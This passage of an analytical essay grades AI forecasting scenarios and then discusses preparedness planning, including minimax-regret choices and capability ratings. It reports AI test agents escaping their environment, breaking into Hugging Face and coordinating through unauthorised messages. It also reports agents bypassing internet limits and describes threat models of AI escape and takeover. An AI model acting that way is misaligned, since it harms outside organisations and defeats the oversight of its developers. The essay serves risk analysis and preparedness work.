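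Institutions and physical processes could also slow progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about AI in general. This objection has less force before 2028, because until then the decisive work happens inside one company, which can improve its own software without approval from institutions such as hospitals. It matters more once robots arrive, with the story's factories making a million a month by the end of 2028. That estimate draws on the conversion of civilian factories in the Second World War and assumes that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. The scenario also includes a calculation that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

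Those comparisons make rapid production more believable, but they don't show that governments would waive the rules for AI-run industrial zones. If building the robots took 15 years, Agent-5 could still advise presidents in the meantime. But it would need people for longer, and they would have more time to find out what it was doing.

The forecast behind the date is weaker. It starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. The choice of trend matters because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is 40 months at the faster rate and 70 at the slower one. The authors then had to guess what length of task AI must master before it can replace OpenBrain's best programmers, and they admitted they were highly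 uncertain about this.

In July 2025 they pushed back their median for such an AI by a year and a half, and in December they corrected a graph because they had produced its curve incorrectly. These changes weaken the case for 2027 in particular, but a loop that starts in 2032 leads to the same choice about Agent-4. The later date would mainly give governments more time to prepare for it.

### Is AI research accelerating yet?

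In July 2026 a runaway loop was still a prediction. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, thought it could come in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He also credited *AI 2027* with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026.

Alexander helped write the story, though, and programming is only part of research. In *AI 2027*, AI does all the programming by June 2027, yet research would still slow by half without OpenBrain's human researchers. Agents that write good code are therefore a step towards the loop, but they don't show that AI can choose the right experiments.

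The doubling time in METR's measurements shortened in 2024, which also fits a feedback loop. But the AI of that year could turn simple requests into working code, according to *AI 2027*, and that is too little help to explain much of the change.

Sceptics could not yet refute the loop by pointing to steady progress. Even *AI 2027* gives early 2026 a multiplier of only 1.5, which would raise total progress by a quarter, and the growing difficulty of research could easily hide a gain of that size. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether AI was already speeding up AI development. Companies could help settle the question by publishing how long similar projects take with and without AI.

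### Plan A

In July 2026, four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* and two others published Plan A, a scenario of what ought to happen. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between America and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A predictive scenario is wrong if people don't act as it describes. Plan A is prescriptive. As Alexander explains, it stipulates that America makes good choices, while all other countries follow their own interests and thwart America when that benefits them. That China would cheat may therefore be a valid objection to the scenario, but that no president would make these choices is not.

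Likelihood still matters to anyone deciding whether to work for the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo expects a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together these figures give about a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

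The plan relies on controlling chips, because the two governments do not trust each other. They first send inspectors to the few companies that design and make AI chips, so that new chips go only to licensed customers. They then use sales records to trace existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Companies would also have to reveal almost everything about their AI systems. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as wanting transparency about "everything but the model weights".

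Both countries then raise a common limit on AI capability step by step. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as good as the best human experts, lock them inside guarded data centres, and set them to work on alignment. The authors do not want a longer delay, because treaties collapse and chips improve. They also assume that China hides the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to become decisive, which gives the official projects a deadline.

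Some critics considered the plan too cautious. Semafor reports that AI accelerationists, who want faster development, reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Alexander answers that the slow path still leads to cancer cures by 2035, and that the plan hardly matters if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s. But the plan would matter in a low or medium future, because the chip controls would still give two governments power over a useful technology without preventing any takeover.

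Others wanted stricter limits. One commenter on the announcement warned that researchers might publish a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make control of large data centres useless. He proposed making it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge. A defender replied that the plan does slow down work on algorithms, and Kokotajlo added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if both governments knew of such a method and kept it secret, each could run superintelligences without the other noticing, so secrecy would not preserve the treaty.

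A contributor to the project preferred to restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. In a separate discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader doubted that such a strange plan would persuade politicians. Some of the strangest parts are also the least necessary. The plan's supplements discuss who should own other galaxies, but an official could fund the monitoring equipment without having an opinion on that.

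Plan A's good outcome also contains threats. Only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so nearly everyone else depends on a dividend that the government could withhold. Whoever sets the common limit on AI can favour some companies over others. Around 2040, governments also give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, to prevent coups and wars. After that, people could not easily correct any flaw they had missed in the alignment research.

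## How well the dated details of AI scenarios have held up

Three of the scenario timelines described so far cover years that have passed. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, runs from 2022 to 2026, and *AI 2027* and *A Medium Scenario* both start in 2025. All three contain mistakes, as their writers expected, but the number depends on what counts as a mistake.

A scenario can be right at four levels. The exact detail is a date, a number or a name. The direction is the way things change, for instance towards fewer office jobs. The mechanism is the set of causes behind the change, and the threat is the harm that people could have prepared for. Suppose the layoffs in the invented timeline come in autumn 2029, after a stock market crash, and that most states have enlarged their unemployment insurance funds by then:

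| Level | In the timeline | What happens | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact detail | Insurers start dismissing a third of their staff in March 2028. | Banks do, in autumn 2029. | No |
| Direction | AI reduces the number of office jobs. | It does. | Yes |
| Mechanism | Agents learn routine office work, and a downturn gives employers an occasion to dismiss people all at once. | Both happen. | Yes |
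| Threat | The insurance funds run out, and households default on their mortgages. | The funds last, and few households default. | Hard to say |

This timeline got the exact details wrong, but a state that acted on it would have done well. It is hard to judge whether the timeline was right about the threat, because the states may have enlarged their funds in response to the warning.

Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to think about, even if each is unlikely. Scoring only the exact details would therefore penalise a writer for the detail that makes a scenario useful. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues wrote *A Medium Scenario* to find threats, so it seems fairer to score the threats, although that score is also the easiest to inflate.

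### Scoring threats without hindsight

A useful description of a threat is broad, because a planner doesn't know which industry or month to expect. After something bad happens, a reader can pick out the passage in a long scenario that resembles it most and ignore the rest. If a scenario names 20 broad, independent threats, and each has a 10 per cent chance of resembling some real event in a given year, the chance of at least one resemblance that year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Scenarios also rarely give a date by which a threat must occur. If the insurance funds have not run out by 2032, the writer can say that they will in 2035.

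A fair score needs criteria set before the events. For the layoffs, the criteria could be that by the end of 2032, at least ten states borrow money to pay unemployment benefits and mortgage defaults double. The scorer also has to list every threat in the scenario and count those that did not happen by their date as false alarms. Serious harms that occurred but were not in the scenario count as misses. The difficulty of each prediction also matters, since almost anyone could have predicted in 2025 that chatbots would improve.

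*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) comes close to this for AI capabilities. For each of five kinds of task, including video and mathematics, it names an easier task that AI had about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20 per cent chance. If those probabilities are accurate, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded ten of its predictions from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

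An early prediction is useful only if people can tell whether it came true. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic of *AI 2027* predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027, apart from the hype-driven scariness already present in 2025. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company, and people could argue for a long time about whether that contradicts the prediction.

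### *What 2026 Looks Like*

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024 out of Kokotajlo's essay and grades them one by one:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, are wrong because of an addition error.) The share of claims that were right fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024. These are good results for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT, especially as all the wrong claims were at least fairly speculative. One of the best claims was that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recover their training costs within about a year.

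The scorer graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several grades after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Listing the claims also took judgement, and a language model asked to extract them found two that the scorer had missed.

Judges also disagree about individual claims. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, and the evaluation counts this among his three most impressive predictions. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him and treated the same claim as a mistake, because companies did train some bigger models, and he agreed. Judges would have had little to disagree about if he had specified in 2021 how much bigger a model had to be.

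The essay was most accurate about the order in which the technology would develop. Kokotajlo expected language models to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work in "bureaucracies" in which several AIs call on one another and check the results. Developers now call these chains of thought and agent frameworks. He also placed the start of the age of the AI assistant in 2026, which he and Collier both consider correct.

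Kokotajlo was right about the year but partly wrong about how assistants would come about. He thought developers would train language models on games, including the negotiation game Diplomacy, and that assistants would play video games with their users. Developers instead trained the models mostly on coding, mathematics and web research. He now thinks he would have foreseen this if he had done a rough calculation, since processing video is expensive and the games would earn little.

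Some events came earlier than in Kokotajlo's essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and that AI first beat people at Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. New chip factories came later than in the essay, where the chip shortage eases in 2024. The shortage actually grew worse. According to the evaluation, seven factories opened between 2022 and 2024, none of which could make the most advanced chips.

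The main social threat in the essay was propaganda. The essay predicted that political groups would use AI to persuade and censor, until by 2026 liberals and conservatives lived on separate internets. Kokotajlo told Collier that this prediction had basically missed. He added that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. On the visible evidence the threat was a false alarm, but he can leave the question open because no measure of the effect was set in 2021. A planner who used the essay to find threats would have learned a lot about coming AI products but prepared for the wrong political crisis.

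There is also a selection effect, because people still discuss this essay partly for how well it turned out. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. *2025 in AI predictions* grades other bold forecasts, many of which failed. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

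### *AI 2027*

When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped that it would "rhyme with reality", which is hard to test. However, they also filled the story with numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared these with what had happened:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
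| Leading company's annual revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each quantitative prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means that AI developed as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story appeared in April 2025. On the story's timeline, its valuation should have reached $500 billion in two months. It took six, and dividing two by six gives a pace of about a third.

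The overall result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so an average of all 15 gives 75 per cent (the median is 84 per cent). Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave 58 to 66 per cent, and they settled on about 65 per cent. Choosing the less flattering method counts in their favour.

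Some of the apparent slowness also comes from the AI Futures Project correcting what it believed in April 2025. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published, but that curve contained an error. Measured against a central trajectory from the project's own model, the pace was 1.04 times as fast. The worst score, 17 per cent, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. One of the team explained at Second Thoughts that this figure is so low mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. When the project wrote the story, it had not seen the result of a randomised trial by METR, which found that programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

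Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the scenario's dates to match the slower pace. The scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the original pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

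This calculation assumes that the rest of the story happens in the same way, only later. But 2025 was the easy part to predict. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI comes later, and an accurate prediction of OpenAI's revenue is weak evidence about whether that loop will work.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the method, and Kokotajlo used about 75 per cent. The update was still the latest grading on the AI Futures Project's blog in late November. The increase doesn't prove that AI sped up, because the team had dropped some older predictions on which AI had been especially slow, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

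Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they used to measure this showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but replacing every measure that goes against the story would produce a good score whatever happened. They also conceded that China did not appear to have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, although it does in the story. The predicted Chinese lag behind the best American models was about right, at six months compared with an actual seven.

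Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who answered fixed questions about 2025 also overestimated progress on benchmarks. They predicted a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year, and the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so *AI 2027* did better there. Writing a story does not seem to have made the *AI 2027* team's forecasts worse than other people's.

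Descriptions without numbers got high marks, but some could hardly have been marked wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one long passage about how developers train a model to follow written rules was already true when they published it. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

### *A Medium Scenario*

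*A Medium Scenario* contains fewer numbers, but several of its predictions are due or nearly due:

| Prediction | Event | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| An AI from Anthropic scores just over 50% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025. | Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 45%, according to a reader of the story. | Close, but the wrong company |
| OpenAI starts a social network of AI-made content in winter 2025–26. | OpenAI and Meta both launched feeds of AI-made videos in September 2025. | Right, but a few months early |
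| GPT-6 appears just under a year after GPT-5. | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, nearly 13 months after GPT-5. | Close |
| GPT-6 is a far smaller advance than GPT-5 was. | It was about 70% as large on one index. | Wrong |
| Unemployment reaches 6% in winter 2026–27. | It was 4.2% in September 2026. | Not yet due, but probably too high |
| AI research still resists automation in spring 2027. | AI companies report rapid automation. | Not yet due, and disputed |

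The dates of product launches were the most accurate part, as they were in Kokotajlo's essay. The effects of those products are much less certain. In the story, nearly one in six teenagers uses a network of AI-made content by May 2026, and many become addicted. The launch of such a product does not show that this many teenagers use it or that many become addicted, and the threat depends on both.

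GPT-6 came out about a month later than predicted, but the prediction about its quality matters more. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 17 points in 13 months, compared with 24 points in 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

American unemployment was about the same in September 2026 as when the story appeared. To reach 6 per cent by February, it would have to rise by nearly two points in five months, roughly as fast as in the winter of 2008–09. In the story, hiring for office work also falls by more than two thirds by autumn 2026. Employment of young people in exposed jobs has weakened, which fits the direction of that prediction and the mechanism of fewer hires rather than mass dismissals, but the effect is much smaller. If the losses remain this small, the trade schools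 will not fill up and Congress will have little reason to pass a basic income.

### The intelligence ceiling in 2026

The story's AI never gets much smarter than a clever person, and by winter 2026–27 making it smarter has already become difficult and expensive.

The Capabilities Index shows no such slowdown. Scores rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, slightly above Epoch AI's figure of 14 or 15 for the recent trend. Progress in mathematics has been faster still. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts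 by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI said that the others could contain errors.

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They wrote that AI could easily surpass every human on fairly narrow tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much of mathematics is like that. Their ceiling applies to general intelligence, the ability to solve difficult and unfamiliar problems. But finding a new argument for a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve looks a lot like that ability, even if checking the proof is routine.

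ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, may be a better test of the ceiling. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI scored about half a per cent in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the foundation's standard set-up. With a set-up that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI, it scored 99.9 per cent. AI still has a clear weakness on the standard set-up, but a gain of 62 points in six months is hard to reconcile with a ceiling.

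The evidence on AI research is more mixed. Anthropic stated in September that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). But people supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. Its staff estimated in April that AI made their coding four times as fast. Lifland and colleagues contrast this with a METR study that measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR itself considered that result too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

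*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) provides the clearest support for the ceiling. In the study, AI agents were given the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. This fits the story's picture of AI that works hard but lacks insight, though the study covers only two cases. Lifland and colleagues also cite preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", or judging which experiments are worth running. *AI 2027* depends on AI becoming very good at this. The test covered only tasks with checkable answers, so it has the same limitation as the mathematics.

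People at the leading AI companies seem to expect more automation. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 of their employees asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. They may have asked only as a precaution, and employees can misjudge their own technology.

The date given for the ceiling is still to come, but the slowdown that should precede the ceiling has not appeared. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues' story includes a more specific test, a benchmark called Starburst that remains unsolved in winter 2026–27 and shows that the models "really aren't that smart". If an AI solved Starburst before then, their prediction would fail by their own criterion.

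### Threats that arrived in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and coordinated through unauthorised messages. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that, according to six research groups, the agents also used at least ten other sites that had not been disclosed.

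*AI 2027* has the strongest claim to have identified this threat. Its first research agent is good at hacking by late 2025, although the danger described there is that criminals might use it. In the story's January 2027, the company's safety team concludes that the next model could break into servers and copy itself there if it escaped. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story in February 2026, they considered AI very good at helping human hackers but were unsure what it could do alone. The break-in five months later resolved much of that uncertainty, about half a year ahead of the story.

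The escape in *AI 2027* is dangerous because an AI might use its freedom to pursue its own goals, whereas the real agents were apparently trying to do well in a test. In that respect they were more like the law firm's agents in *A Medium Scenario*, which forge signatures to get a job done. Only safety researchers care about the forgeries in that story, but after the real break-in, Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators from both parties.

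Neither story contains a dated prediction that AI agents would break into an outside company in 2026, so both get credit only in hindsight, when a reader who knows what happened finds the matching passage. That still seems worth something, since the passages are specific and appeared a year before the event. *What 2026 Looks Like* has a weaker claim to credit because its prediction concerns staged tests rather than real victims. Kokotajlo predicted that researchers would set up situations in which an AI could profit from treachery and then argue about the results. Collier confirms that this happened often in 2025.

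Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies' incidents began in tests of hacking ability, which none of the three stories treats as a possible source of harm. *AI 2027* also rates its leading company as well protected against criminal hackers and disloyal employees by this point. Lifland and colleagues now doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic deserve that rating, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents. A fair count for the three stories would weigh the partial hit against these misses, as well as the propaganda that hardly appeared and the Chinese consolidation that did not take place.

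The companies' response does not fit the stories well either. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee does not vote on giving up the best model until October 2027, when a Chinese rival is two months behind. The real companies paused a year earlier, without a vote and with competitors less than two months behind, so a tight race evidently does not rule out a pause. But a few weeks' delay is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its best model for good, and no laboratory has yet had to decide whether to do that.

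## How threats found in scenarios become preparations

*AI 2027* described an AI that could break into servers more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A reader could benefit from that warning only by turning it into preparations, such as an agreement on who would shut the agents down and on what authority. Getting from a story to preparations takes five steps:

1. List the threats in the story, without incidental details such as dates and company names.
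2. Mark the futures (low, medium or high) in which each threat could occur.
3. Name what would have to exist before the threat arrives, such as a law, a fund or a trained team.
4. Choose which of these measures to pay for.
5. Set signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that show which kind of future is arriving.

For some of the threats in the scenarios described so far, the first three steps might produce this:

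| Threat | Low | Medium | High | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors abandon AI, and lenders lose their money | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely | Limits on what banks and pension funds lend to data centres |
| Criminals use open models to hack hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | A team that can restore the hospitals' computers |
| Employers dismiss two million office workers within a year | No | Yes | Yes | Insurance funds large enough to pay them |
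| An AI takes control of a government's systems | No | No | Yes | A tested way to cut off its computing power |

A planner can also start with possible futures and work out how to prepare for each. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 officials, researchers and people from AI companies discussed five scenarios for 2030. A summary chart pairs each scenario with its dangers and a response. If AI stalls, the danger is misuse, and governments should promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences. If two or more controllable superintelligences exist, the danger is "hyperwar", and governments should cooperate to prevent it. The chart lists misuse only under the stall, although criminals would be unlikely to stop misusing AI in the other four scenarios. The written recommendations treat misuse as a general problem,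 but someone who expected fast progress and read only the chart might neglect cyber defences.

Leaving out whole scenarios can also hide threats. The Government Office for Science says that Britain's health department adapted three of the office's five scenarios and assumed AI would be highly capable, because it mainly wanted to know how the health service should use such AI. The department left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, although hospitals have good reason to fear the widespread malicious use of AI in Open Frontier.

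For the third step, it helps to imagine the threat arriving today. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally force the cloud company to switch the computers off. It can answer these questions without knowing how likely the escape is.

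### Britain's plan for the wrong virus

Governments often choose what to prepare for by estimating how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, then concentrating on the risks that score highest. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, British risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza highest from 2005 until just before Covid-19. Officials told a new health secretary that a pandemic had a 3 per cent chance of occurring in any given year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people.

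The ranking was right that a pandemic deserved attention. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 15 years is about 37 per cent. But officials had planned for influenza, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that they did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as Covid-19 did. They also did not expect anyone to be able to contain an influenza pandemic. So they planned to cope with the effects of the disease and gave no thought to suppressing it, according to the inquiry findings quoted in The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*

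Planners should have treated the type of virus as an incidental detail. They could have replaced influenza with a disease that spreads before people feel ill and checked whether the plan still worked. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) found that the government had never properly tested its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

Ranking is even less suitable for AI. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those it expects less than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues object that this excludes the kind of unfamiliar risk that advanced AI poses. People planning for AI usually face deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. They can look for measures that work tolerably well whatever happens, as American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already do.

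### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a government can afford either an incident-response team, which steps in when AI systems fail or attackers misuse them, or a retraining programme for people who lose their jobs. It can also do nothing. These invented losses, in billions of dollars, include the cost of the measure itself:

| Choice | Low future | Medium future | High future |
|---|---|---|---|
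| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Incident-response team | 5 | 25 | 65 |
| Retraining programme | 10 | 20 | 105 |

The retraining programme costs 10. In the medium future it reduces the other losses from 40 to 10, but in the high future only from 100 to 95, because AI soon takes the new jobs as well.

The regret of a choice is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss available in the same future. The smallest losses are 0 in the low future, 20 in the medium one and 65 in the high one. Subtracting them gives the regrets:

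| Choice | Low future | Medium future | High future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Incident-response team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Retraining programme | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the government picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, which is the team. The team is the best choice only in the high future, but in the other futures it is at most 5 worse than the best choice. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, so officials who disagree completely about the future of AI can still agree on the team.

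They do have to agree on the losses, which are also guesses. If the team turned out to be useless, the losses with it would equal the losses from doing nothing plus the team's cost of 5. The team's largest regret would be 25 and the retraining programme's would fall to 10, so the government should choose retraining.

The rule also gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. Suppose someone adds a future in which attackers take over the team and use its access to government computers. The losses are 150 with the team, 110 with retraining and 100 with neither. The team's largest regret rises to 50, and choosing neither becomes the best option, with a largest regret of 35. A planner therefore still has to make a rough judgement about which futures are likely enough to include.

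### When probabilities change the choice

An official who does trust some probabilities can multiply each loss by the chance of its future and add the results. This gives the average loss for each choice:

| Chance of low, medium and high | Do nothing | Team | Retraining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 38 | 25 | 26.5 | Team |
| 20%, 75%, 5% | 35 | 23 | 22.25 | Retraining |
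| 90%, 8%, 2% | 5.2 | 7.8 | 12.7 | Do nothing |

Moving five percentage points of probability from the high future to the medium one would make retraining better than the team. If L, M and H are the chances of the low, medium and high futures, doing nothing is best when L is greater than 3M + 7H, retraining is best when M is greater than L + 8H, and the team is best otherwise. So doing nothing is best only if the low future is more than 75 per cent likely. Retraining is best only if the medium future is more than 50 per cent likely, or more than 85 per cent if the high future has a 10 per cent chance.

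These limits show which disagreements are worth settling. Two advisers might both put the chance of a low future at 20 per cent. If one puts the chance of a high future at 10 per cent and the other at 50 per cent, both should choose the team. If their figures for a high future are 5 and 10 per cent, they should make different choices, even though they seem close to agreement. But the averages for the team and retraining are then so similar that a wrong choice would make little difference.

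Convergence Analysis expects probabilities to matter in most real decisions, because a strategy usually works in some scenarios and fails in others. Planners then have to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. They can postpone estimating probabilities until they know which ones would change their choice.

### Rating what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues try to apply this kind of planning to a whole government. Their paper, written in summer 2026 at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, covers four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks.

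For each class, the team chose three questions with two possible answers each, which give eight combinations, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team aimed for variety without considering likelihood, but chose the most severe scenario when several fitted a combination. Eight scenarios in each of four classes should make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

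The team then listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and its target. One example is containing a deployment, or cutting off an AI system that is already in use. A rater judges each capability in each scenario by five criteria:

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
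| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much does it change the outcome? | Negligible, partial or major |
| Externalities | How much harm does the measure itself do? | Low, significant or severe |

If a capability fails a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether it is applicable, the rater leaves the rest blank. The rater also divides the scenario into a sequence of moments, because the ratings depend on timing. For the model that copies itself, the rater judges the cut-off's effectiveness at the first moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and that government could reach the computers. To decide whether the government could improvise the cut-off, the rater considers the last moment before waiting would make things worse.

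Governments can apply different rules to the finished ratings. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, is at least partly effective and is not severely harmful. Despite its name, this rule does not compare losses as the regret calculation does. A stricter rule counts only scenarios in which the capability has a major effect, and another counts only those in which nothing can replace it.

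Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or nearly first under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that if this result holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. But most of the rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, so similar rankings are to be expected. Under the rule that requires a major effect, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, or about one, while cutting off a deployed system qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. A government that wants to stop a crisis, rather than coordinate its response to one, would therefore have different priorities.

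The ratings also suggest where improvisation would fail. The gap between the capabilities a government would need and those it could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but only 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. Health services and security agencies already have some of the capabilities needed for the last two. Of the 13 capabilities rated so far, 12 were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, but none was in a power-concentration scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". This may mean that the list lacks the capabilities needed there, or that an emergency response is the wrong remedy.

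These findings are provisional, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Each complete round of rating all 65 in 28 scenarios would require 1,820 sets of judgements. The team members assigned the ratings themselves, and nobody has experience of a government trying to contain a runaway AI. The method also assumes a generally competent government, so each country would have to check separately which capabilities it really has.

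The choice of scenarios also favours high futures. Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their scenarios could happen in at least two of the Government Office for Science's five futures, but they judged only 14 per cent to be compatible with Slow Burn, one of the five. They weighted every scenario equally, partly to avoid making predictions, but they acknowledge that the mix of scenarios then implicitly determines how much weight each kind of future gets. Someone who mainly expects a low or medium future would need a different mix of scenarios.

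### Twelve terrorist attacks and three natural disasters

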